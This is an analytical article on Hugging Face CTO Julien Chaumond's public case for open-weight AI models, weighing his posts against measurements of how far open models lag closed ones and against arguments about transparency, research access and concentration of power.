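# Julien Chaumond's public arguments for open-weight models and open-source AI

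## Who Julien Chaumond is and what he has said in public

Julien Chaumond is a French engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. He publicly argues for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, mostly in posts of a sentence or two on X (@julien_c). Hugging Face's long statements usually come from Clément Delangue, its chief executive and another co-founder, and readers can easily credit Chaumond with arguments that only Delangue has made.

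According to a personal notes page titled *Julien Chaumond*, he studied applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique, took a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Stanford, co-founded a social e-reading start-up called Glose, and advised the French economy ministry on digital affairs. The page is a thin source, but Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile on the site of Sequoia, a venture firm that has invested in Hugging Face, also places him at the ministry around 2016, when he and Delangue joined forces in New York. The two took an online Stanford engineering course with a study group of about three dozen people, including Thomas Wolf, a scientist turned patent lawyer who played in a band with Chaumond. According to Contrary Research's *Hugging Face*, Delangue became chief executive of the new company, Chaumond chief technology officer and Wolf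 chief science officer.

Their first product was a chatbot aimed mainly at teenagers, according to Digital Journal's *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse* (2026). By Eifling's account, its users exchanged more than a billion messages. The company changed direction in October 2018, when Google published BERT, a language model that ran only on Google's own software framework, TensorFlow. Within a week Hugging Face had a version working in PyTorch, a rival framework, and gave it away. Researchers adopted it, and the company gradually moved from building a chatbot to publishing tools and then to hosting other people's models on what it calls the Hub. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (September 2026), Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on Hugging Face.

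The BERT episode matters for Chaumond's later arguments because his company's first real success depended on another company's decision to release a model. Google had paid to train BERT and chose to publish it, and Chaumond's company repackaged it.

### What a user can do with downloaded weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers compare the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and the program has the model.

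The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Users send text to those servers and get text back, so the developer can see the request, set the price, refuse the customer, or change or retire the model. People who download a model's weights can run it without going through the developer. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, a Hugging Face employee gave the example of Whisper Web, a transcription tool based on an open model from OpenAI. It loads the weights onto a reporter's own computer and then works without a connection, so the recording never has to leave the machine.

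The owner of a copy can also keep the same version running for years, examine its internal activity while it works, and fine-tune it (train it further on new data to change what it does). They can publish the altered version if the licence allows it. The original developer cannot recall any of these copies.

Whether someone can run a downloaded model depends largely on its size. A model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, takes up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. At 16 bits, a model of 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a process called quantisation, reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes with some loss of quality, and a good laptop can hold it. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests many of these releases on his own machines, expected the smallest Qwen 3 models to run on an iPhone and the 32-billion-parameter one to fit on his 64-gigabyte Mac with room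 to spare (Willison, 2025, *Qwen 3 offers a case study*). Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, described a model of 1.6 trillion parameters that makes an 865-gigabyte download. That is already little more than 4 bits per parameter, so further rounding will not make it small enough for a laptop. Anyone may download it, but most people who want to use it will have to rent servers from a provider of their choice.

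### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

People in the field, including Hugging Face's staff, often call all of these models "open source". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, set out the stricter usage in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). He calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained weights, and open-source only if the developer also publishes the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the whole process. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT series, are available only through their developers' services.

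By this usage, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. OLMo is open-source, and so is SmolLM, a family of small models that Hugging Face trained. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them. The label applies to individual models rather than to the companies that make them. For example, the French company Mistral became known for its open-weight releases in 2023, but Willison noted that only one of the two transcription models it released in February 2026 had open weights.

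Willison remarked that Qwen 3 has "baked in opinions about the status of Taiwan". Someone with the weights can elicit those opinions, measure them and try to train them away. But they would need records that Alibaba has not published to learn whether the opinions came from the original training text or from later, deliberate training.

Whether a model counts as open source also depends on its licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen mostly Apache 2.0, and both allow nearly any use, including resale. Llama's licence includes an acceptable-use policy and requires products to display the words "Built with Llama". Lambert says that custom licences like this are not open-source licences. The 1998 Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against fields of use, and an acceptable-use policy rules some uses out. Llama therefore falls short of "open source" on both its data and its terms,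 while DeepSeek and Qwen fall short only on data. The terms can matter more in practice. In a passage that Willison quotes, Lambert warned that restrictive licences may lead a company's IT department to reject Llama outright.

### The record

Chaumond's public statements consist of his posts on X, his comments on the Hub, and a few interviews and talks, including an early interview about BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the open model BLOOM. Many of his posts are a few words long. The notes page on his career describes him as a builder who turns up "in the commit history, not the keynote", and the record supports that description.

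Chaumond's fullest recent public statement is *This is where we are right now* (2026), which describes running Qwen3.6 27B on an offline MacBook Pro on 24 April. He used llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, and Pi, a coding agent that lets a model read and edit files and run commands. For "non-trivial tasks" on Hugging Face's own code, he wrote, the result "feels very, very close to hitting the latest Opus in Claude". Opus was Anthropic's top model line at the time. He also called local models "the second revolution of AI" and gave four reasons for wanting them: "efficiency, security, privacy, sovereignty".

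The comparison with Opus is one expert's impression of work on code that he knows well. Privacy, sovereignty, efficiency and security are the nearest thing in his recent posts to a stated case for open models, but he lists them without arguing for them. Open weights support privacy fairly directly, since text that stays on the laptop reaches no provider. They also support sovereignty, if that means that no supplier can switch the model off. Efficiency depends on the task and the hardware. Security is the least clear of the four. A local model keeps company code away from outside servers, but a user who cannot see the training data can do little to rule out behaviour that someone planted there. As he gives them, all four are reasons for wanting access to the weights, and none requires open source in the strict sense.

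He wrote about the same model in other posts. In one he explained how to run llama.cpp with multi-token prediction, a technique that speeds up output by having the model draft several words ahead and then check them in a single pass. In another he was pleased with a tool that used Qwen3.6 27B to turn plain language into computer commands. Both posts are among the roughly 30 items on traeai's *Julien Chaumond*, a page that automatically collects and summarises his posts. Only a handful of the items are tagged as open source or open models, and a tag doesn't show whether he argued anything in the post. The summaries are unreliable, so only his own words are good evidence of his views.

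There is far less on DeepSeek and Llama. None of the posts that traeai lists mentions DeepSeek or Meta's Llama models (llama.cpp, despite its name, runs models from many developers). DeepSeek released V4 on the day of the MacBook post. A few hours before that post, Chaumond posted *It's going to be a few very interesting weeks* (2026), a single line on open versus closed AI that mentions no model. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show what he thinks of DeepSeek. The closest item on Llama is indirect. Around spring 2024, he posted on the Hub to thank WizardLM, a group known for fine-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral models, for "advancing AI for all of us".

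Chaumond joked in an undated post from 2026 that Hugging Face was upgrading its infrastructure "so we can host Le Chaton Fat", and added his congratulations. The phrase seems to play on Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, and traeai tags the post with Mistral's name. In its summary, traeai also claims that Hugging Face raised €3 billion, but nothing Chaumond wrote supports this.

He follows other Chinese developers too. In January 2025 he upvoted MiniMax's article announcing the open release of its MiniMax-01 models. In another undated post, "K3 > GLM 5.2?", he asks whether one Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is better than another, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but gives no grounds for either answer. Lambert's timeline puts the release of K3 in July 2026 and the release of GLM-5.3, which replaced GLM-5.2, in August, so Chaumond probably wrote the post between the two.

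One post hints at an argument: "if even palantir advocates for open models now..." Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, so the implied point is presumably that open models can hardly be reckless if such a security-minded company wants them. This argument is weaker than it looks because Palantir builds its products around models that other companies train, and it gains when those models are cheap and easy to swap. Lambert lists this motive among the reasons companies support openness, since a business does well when the goods its product depends on become commodities.

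In a comment on the Hub in about 2024, he announced that Hugging Face had switched two of its software projects, including the tool text-embeddings-inference, "back to Apache 2", so the company had for a time put its own software under other terms. In another comment from around then, he advised a developer to run the language model "in the cloud" and only the speech components on the device. By April 2026 he was running the language model on his laptop and calling it a revolution. The two remarks are about different products, but he does not seem to have started out as a purist about local AI.

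### "open/acc" and a grinning emoji

In early 2025, Chaumond's profile page on the Hugging Face Hub listed him as a member of an organisation called "open/ acc". Organisations on the Hub are shared accounts that people use to publish models or simply to gather. The name is a play on "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, an online movement that took shape around 2022. Its followers believe that technological progress, especially in AI, should go as fast as possible, and they mostly oppose rules meant to slow it. Replacing "effective" with "open" ties that enthusiasm for speed to openness.

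This is weak evidence, because joining an organisation takes one click. The same page lists more than fifty organisations, including the Paris AI Running Club, a group for demonstrations of the Godot game engine, and one called "Test".

Chaumond also posted a comment on the Hub that reads, in full, "e/acc" followed by a grinning face. Neighbouring entries in Hugging Face's log of his activity suggest it dates from about March 2024. He might have written it as a supporter, to tease a supporter, or to cheer on a quick piece of engineering in the slang of the time. Effective accelerationism includes definite claims about how fast AI should develop and what governments should leave alone, but Chaumond asserts none of them in the comment or by joining the group. In the lecture, Lambert places e/acc under capitalism and lists scientific progress, fear of concentrated power and the freedom of users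 as separate motives for wanting open models. A person can hold any of those three and reject the capitalist one. On the same profile, Chaumond summarises his interests as "ML/AI for everyone".

### His commercial interest

Chaumond has money at stake in the spread of open models. Hugging Face lets people share models on the Hub for free and makes money from paid accounts, business subscriptions, and computing power to run the models. Four of the nine articles listed by title on his profile in early 2025 announce arrangements with companies that run models for a fee. By July 2026 the company had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to the introduction to an interview by Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI*. In late August, Fortune (2026) put revenue at roughly $150 million a year. If the best developers all stopped releasing weights,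 the Hub would slowly fill with second-rate models and customers would have less reason to pay. Co-founders also normally own part of their company, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase was still to come in mid-November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026).

This interest lies much more in open weights than in open source. A Llama model with a restrictive licence and secret training data brings the Hub as much traffic as an equally popular OLMo model. The four benefits Chaumond listed in April fit this interest, since users can get all of them without seeing the training data. However, Hugging Face has also spent money on fully open models of its own.

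Chaumond may be right about open models, but his company sells hosting for them, which is a good reason to test his claims against measurements made by people who do not. Hugging Face did, however, give away its version of BERT in 2018, when it was still a chatbot company and had no hosting business to protect.

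## Whether open models are catching up with closed ones

On 24 April 2026, Chaumond predicted "a few very interesting weeks for open versus closed AI". He did not say which side he expected to benefit.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released closed models that month, Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Open releases included Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on 7 April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and DeepSeek's V4 on the day of the post. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 on it, Opus 4.7 156.2, Kimi K2.6 151.6 and GLM-5.1 149.9. DeepSeek itself put its larger V4 model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash*.

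No open model overtook the closed ones in the next few weeks. The big open release came in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 but lost to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. Moonshot had scheduled that for 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. So open developers took about fourteen weeks to reach the level closed models had reached the day before Chaumond's post.

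People who say that open models are catching up may mean that the lag is short, that it is shrinking, or that it will vanish. Chaumond's posts support only the claim that the lag is short, and only for his own kind of work. In the post from his MacBook, he found Qwen3.6 27B very close to the latest Opus on Hugging Face's code. He has posted nothing comparable about a trend and has not given the lag in months.

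The MacBook post is bold even as a claim about a short lag, because the latest Opus was then only eight days old. Alibaba's top model of the same generation, Qwen 3.6 Max, scores 150.2 on Epoch's index, six points below Opus 4.7 and about level with Opus 4.5 from the previous November. A version small enough for a laptop is unlikely to do better overall. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching the frontier "within a year or less", a much longer lag than eight days. Chaumond may still be right about his own tasks, since a programmer who knows the code well and checks each step might not notice the difference.

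### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model to match its score. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.89 on Epoch's index, on 24 November 2025. The first open-weight model in Epoch's table to reach that score is GLM-5.1, with 149.94, released 134 days (4.4 months) later, on 7 April 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the same comparison on different tests, covering coding, web research and office work. On those, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

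The agreement is reassuring, but the result depends heavily on which closed model is used. GPT-5 reached Opus 4.5's level earlier. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and it scores 150.00. GLM-5.1 falls 0.06 points short of that score, so the first open model to match GPT-5 is Kimi K2.6, released 256 days after it. The lag is therefore four months when measured from Opus 4.5 and more than eight when measured from GPT-5, even though the two closed models score only about a tenth of a point apart. That difference is not meaningful, because Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 runs from 146 to 158. Epoch's published average of four months is at the low end of the lags that such comparisons give.

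Raschka, who writes books on building language models, works in the other direction, from the day an open model's weights came out back to the first public closed model with at least the same score. This always produces a figure for the newest open model, but it leaves out any closed model that no open one has matched. The lag also grows between open releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

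### The current figures

The most quoted estimate comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), whose *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* was published by Epoch in May. They found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka's more recent figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached almost six months earlier, so the lag is about twice as long for buyers who cannot use Chinese models.

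Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well in cybersecurity as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Epoch's four-month figure is an average over several models and several months, while Raschka's three-month figure describes one model on one day, soon after a strong release. The gap also depends on the task. Open developers have concentrated on programming, which has plenty of public code to train on and answers that a computer can check. Open models are weaker with photographs, and the flagship GLM models could not process images at all.

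Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The clearest evidence comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July report by the British government's AI Security Institute. On 70 short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

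A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can (2^(4.4/5.5)). The difference hardly matters for tasks that both can complete.

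### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that open models are catching up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an update of DeepSeek's R1 matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), open models took 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues say the time to catch up halves with each era.

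That trend rests on three data points, and the last depends on which model marks the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it the first reliable agent, but they report that GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If Cloutier and colleagues had used that model instead, the time open models took to catch up would have fallen by less than a third.

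Other evidence also suggests that the gap is shrinking. AISI put it at four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months.

But Epoch's general measure moved the other way, from an average lag of three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On this measure, the best open model of late 2026 was about as far behind at release as Llama had been more than two years before. The lag has narrowed in coding and perhaps in cybersecurity, but the broad measures do not show that it is shrinking overall.

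One dated forecast has already tested the claim that the lag will vanish. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) takes its date from a line fitted in June to open models' lag behind closed ones on the main Artificial Analysis index and extended to zero. Dborin did not believe the forecast and repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures, where the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement came from coding, where the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count, which used a different index from the same firm, but a three-month lag is not close to zero on either index.

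In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert argued that a new open model sets off talk of parity every four to six months, while the real gap stays at about six months. He attributed the lag to closed developers moving on to another kind of work by the time open developers have matched them on one. He expected a lag of six to nine months to continue, and thought that open models would need a fundamental advance to win, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training.

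Four days before Chaumond's April post, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, added an economic reason. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers who would switch to a cheaper open model if it did the same job, so they have to keep finding work that open models cannot do. He named accounting, law and healthcare as likely areas, where training data is more private than it is for code.

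Kimi K3 led Nathan Lambert to shorten his estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. In July he wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months. That is a substantial revision in five months by someone who follows these models for a living, and it counts against his earlier figure. It doesn't undermine his explanation of how the gap persists, since a closed developer can keep a three-month lead as well as a nine-month one.

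### Test scores, unreleased models and distillation

The lag estimates above all rely on test scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they had chosen, yet they kept using Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools but largely to the limits of benchmarks, since developers can train models on practice tasks that closely resemble a public test.

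Lambert assumes that Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American ones do. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, from August, he pointed out that Zhipu's scores directly affect its share price. But he thinks it naive to attribute the Chinese models' success to this focus. Closed developers have the same problem, and he cites Google's Gemini 3, which had superb scores but which few people used as an agent. Tuning for benchmarks probably makes the open models' measured lag somewhat too short. When he used open models himself, he noticed that they performed less well in long sessions and needed restarting more often.

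Unreleased models also complicate the comparison, because every published lag is counted from a public release. Lambert thinks it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models in-house than their Chinese rivals do. He estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while the American companies take months. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February, 114 days before the public got Fable. If Fable 5.1 was also released 114 days after training ended, counting from the end of training would raise Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 178.

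This delay matters for judging which companies have the best technology, but much less to customers, who cannot use an unreleased model. It also does not explain away the faster catch-up that Cloutier and colleagues found, because such delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it.

Open developers may be catching up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and if so they may always need a leading model to copy. In February, Lambert thought constant distillation from closed models probably accounted for a large part of the catch-up. By July he judged that it had contributed little to Kimi K3, and in August he denied that it was the major factor behind GLM-5.3.

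Lambert's reason is that developers now train models differently. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a simulated working environment and the training process rewards success. A rival can collect a closed model's answers, but these don't include the environments or the systems for running them at scale. Zhipu said that it built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model much more of this training. Lambert's argument is plausible, though it rests on his judgement and on what the companies say about themselves. He also mentions a recent paper showing simple ways to extract a closed model's hidden reasoning, which Chinese developers could be using.

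Even if open developers never distil closed models, they still benefit from the leading companies' spending. Lambert reports that leading American companies pay data firms enormous sums for new training environments, which followers later buy at a steep discount. If the closed companies stopped advancing, open models might well catch up, but their developers would then have to pay for the next advance themselves.

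### Delangue's engine and car

In an interview, Turing Post asked Delangue about Lambert's doubt that open models would catch up soon, or perhaps ever. He replied that the comparison is unfair because a closed service may include tools, software that directs the model and sometimes several models, while an open release is only the weights. He said it was like complaining that "My engine is never going to be better than the car". Chaumond's recent posts contain no similar argument.

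Delangue has a point about the measurements. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as complete systems, with other models to fall back on. Some of the measured lag may therefore come from the systems around the models. But the user of a closed service gets the complete system, while someone who downloads an open model has to build the rest or find it elsewhere. A fair comparison would set a complete open system against a complete closed one, as Chaumond did in April when he put Qwen inside the coding agent Pi and compared the result with Opus in Claude.

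Delangue also said he thinks the gap has been shrinking, but that closeness on a benchmark is not what matters most, because a local model can be worth using for its price, privacy and control. The price differences are large. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For a company with millions of routine tasks, that saving could easily outweigh a five-month lag, and it would be a good reason to use open models even if they never caught up.

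### Chaumond's early forecast about very large models

Chaumond once doubted that building ever-larger models mattered much to ordinary companies. In an interview from around 2021, DagsHub's *Large models in production with 🤗 HuggingFace CTO Julien Chaumond*, he said he was not excited about huge models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 because "nobody is really going to use them out of the box in production". He thought they were useful for testing infrastructure, and he was enthusiastic about training one in the open through BigScience. But he said most companies wanted to classify things, such as spam or abusive messages, and the efficient way to do that was to fine-tune a model about the size of BERT.

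This was a fair description of his customers at the time but a poor forecast. Delangue told Turing Post that 99% of AI workloads were calls to "massive proprietary models". He gave no source, and the figure looks too high. By August, Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But the top-ranked open models are enormous too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Open developers have stayed close to the frontier partly by building larger models, the line of research that had not excited Chaumond.

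In his defence, "out of the box" now means something different. The original GPT-3 only continued the text it was given, so companies had good reason to adapt a model before relying on it. Developers now do much of that work before release, by training models to follow instructions. Chaumond's own habits have changed too. Qwen3.6 27B, the model in his MacBook post, is roughly eighty times the size of the largest original BERT, and he doesn't mention fine-tuning it.

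The preference for smaller models continues at Hugging Face, where Delangue predicts that a big closed service may one day handle 5% of a user's tokens, with specialised or local models handling the rest. By February, Lambert had heard from several companies that wanted small, specialised open models for repetitive work, but found that hardly anyone was making them.

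## Transparency, research access and the concentration of power

Chaumond made his fullest known case for openness in the DagsHub interview where he also doubted the value of ever-larger models. The interview is undated, but he mentions Hugging Face's online course as newly released and the BigScience research project as just starting, which suggests that it took place in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

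Chaumond argued that researchers working on bias, ethics or energy use could not properly examine the largest models because each belonged to a single company, such as OpenAI or Google. He also objected to a prediction he had read in blog posts, that 1% of people would build AI and the other 99% would consume it, calling this "absolutely not the future that we want". His recent posts don't repeat either argument, though the "sovereignty" in his list from April 2026 comes close to the second.

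### BigScience and BLOOM

Chaumond's answer to the research problem was to train a very large model in public. Hugging Face helped to organise BigScience, which brought companies and universities together for this purpose. Thomas Wolf called it the CERN of machine learning, after the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly. Chaumond said he was interested in the process as well as the finished model. He wanted the group to decide publicly how to choose better text than a scrape of Reddit, how to balance the sources, and how to represent every language. He expected the project to take a year to a year and a half.

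BigScience kept to that schedule and released BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. More than a thousand researchers contributed, and they trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French state. They published the weights, the code and a detailed account of the 1.6 terabytes of training text, but restricted access to parts of the text itself.

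BLOOM covers 46 human languages, including several African and Indian ones that commercial developers had neglected. But English made up about 30% of its training text, which left out German, Russian and Japanese. BLOOM never rivalled the best closed models on English tests. Its licence bans a list of harmful uses, so it fails the Open Source Definition for the same reason as Llama's.

BLOOM was more useful for studying energy use. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat calculated that the electricity used directly for training caused about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, and that the total was about 50 tonnes when they included idling machines and the manufacture of the equipment. Outsiders could only guess at such figures for GPT-3, so this is the kind of research that Chaumond said closed models prevented.

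However, to get their answer, the three researchers needed records of BLOOM's training run and hardware, not its weights. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can measure how much electricity the model uses to answer a question, but only Moonshot knows how much training took.

### What researchers can learn from weights alone

Chaumond's claim was too strong in the case of bias, because researchers can often test for it without seeing inside the model. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru sent photographs to three companies' closed face-analysis services and found, from the answers alone, that the services misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

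Closed services make it harder for other researchers to repeat a study. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI chose to keep the model available to them. Nobody can withdraw BLOOM in this way, because researchers can download its weights and run it themselves.

Access to weights also allows measurements that a closed service usually blocks. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of particular books a model had memorised. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 100-token passages and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 separate ones, so it exceeds one half only if the model gives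 each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5). With one half as the threshold for memorisation, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book and far less of most other books.

The method requires the model's exact probability for a text that the researcher chooses, which commercial services rarely provide. It gave Cooper and colleagues strong evidence about training data that Meta had not published. But they would need the data itself to determine whether Meta had trained on a full copy of the book or on the many websites that quote it. Researchers would also need the data to confirm that a book was absent, because models do not memorize most of their training text and a low score therefore does not rule a book out.

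So Chaumond's research argument is partly a case for open weights and partly for open source in the strict sense. Developers have been moving away from strict open source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records from the Hub, found that in 2025, for the first time, open-weight models without adequate information about their training data overtook models that met the main open-source criteria. In April 2026, Chaumond was happy with Qwen's weights alone. He may think, reasonably, that weights are enough for a programmer, but they would not have satisfied the researchers he spoke up for in 2021.

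In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, is otherwise scathing about the motives on both sides of the debate.

Delangue has extended the argument from researchers to governments. He told TIME that regulators cannot regulate what they do not understand. That is true, but a regulator with legal powers could demand a closed developer's records, and might learn more from them than from downloading a model. Hugging Face's own report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), says that regulatory review benefits from transparency about a model's architecture, training and evaluation. Releasing the weights alone provides little of that transparency.

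### From more builders to dispersed power

Chaumond's remark about the 1% is often the starting point for a larger claim, that open weights keep power from collecting in a few companies. He did not make that claim in the interview. Reaching it takes several more steps, and most of them come from Delangue:

1. A small minority could end up building AI while everyone else merely uses it. Chaumond took this from the blog posts and did not say how likely he found it. Delangue treats it as one of two paths now open.
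2. This would be a bad outcome. Chaumond gave no reason beyond preferring a world in which everyone can build. Delangue told TIME that the biggest risk to society is power and understanding in the hands of a few, especially profit-seeking companies.
3. More people will build if models are easy to obtain and use. This is Chaumond's premise.
4. People who build on open models own their AI, while customers of closed services rent it. Delangue said this on CNBC in September, in a passage quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
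5. Many owners will act as a check on the largest companies. This too is Delangue's, who told TIME that "more democratization creates more counterpowers and fewer risks".

Chaumond's premise is mostly about ease of use. He pointed out that a software engineer needs years of training and support, and he hoped that machine learning would let anyone build things, whatever their academic background. He also wanted people to try models for themselves until they had a feel for the limits, because a model is always an approximation based on particular data. Closed models can serve both purposes, and closed services may do as much as open weights to help everyone build with AI. While announcing that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, Huang told CNBC that people should use closed models as much as they can because they are ready to use and very good, and that Nvidia's own staff used several closed coding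 tools.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model for its own records gains some independence, but it still cannot train the next model, which takes an enormous amount of computing power, and it has little influence over the companies that can. In the same interview, Chaumond predicted that each use of machine learning would get cheaper while total spending on computing would "definitely" rise. He was pleased about this, since companies that sell machine-learning tools could earn money from the computing as well. But much of the power may then go to whoever supplies the computing.

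### Ball, Kirsch and Barak on who gains

The 2026 dispute over open weights was about this last step. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, argued that open weights reduce investment and lead to the state providing AI. Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, argued that they move profit to the companies that provide computing power. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argued that they have a decentralising effect.

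Ball's worry rests on the high cost of training a frontier model, which a company must pay before the model earns anything. If competitors can download an equally good model, they can sell access to it for little more than the cost of running it, and the company that paid for the training cannot recover its money. Private investors then stop funding training, and only governments are still willing to pay for it.

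This would require open models to be so close to the frontier that customers stop paying for the best models, and they are not that close yet. A lead of a few months has so far been worth a lot to closed developers, and broad measures do not show it disappearing. But Artzi thinks that if Chinese open models do win, the leading American start-ups could hardly justify their valuations on their apps and servers alone, which supports the first half of Ball's argument.

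Artzi also asks who would pay instead. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but they can't supply a supercomputer. He suspects that Chinese developers benefit from state subsidies, though he warns that outsiders can't establish how much. BLOOM also gives Ball's argument some support, since the project Chaumond admired most ran on a government's machines, and CERN, to which Wolf compared it, is an intergovernmental laboratory. Ball presents state provision as a danger, but it was close to what BigScience planned, though a public research model is still far from a state monopoly.

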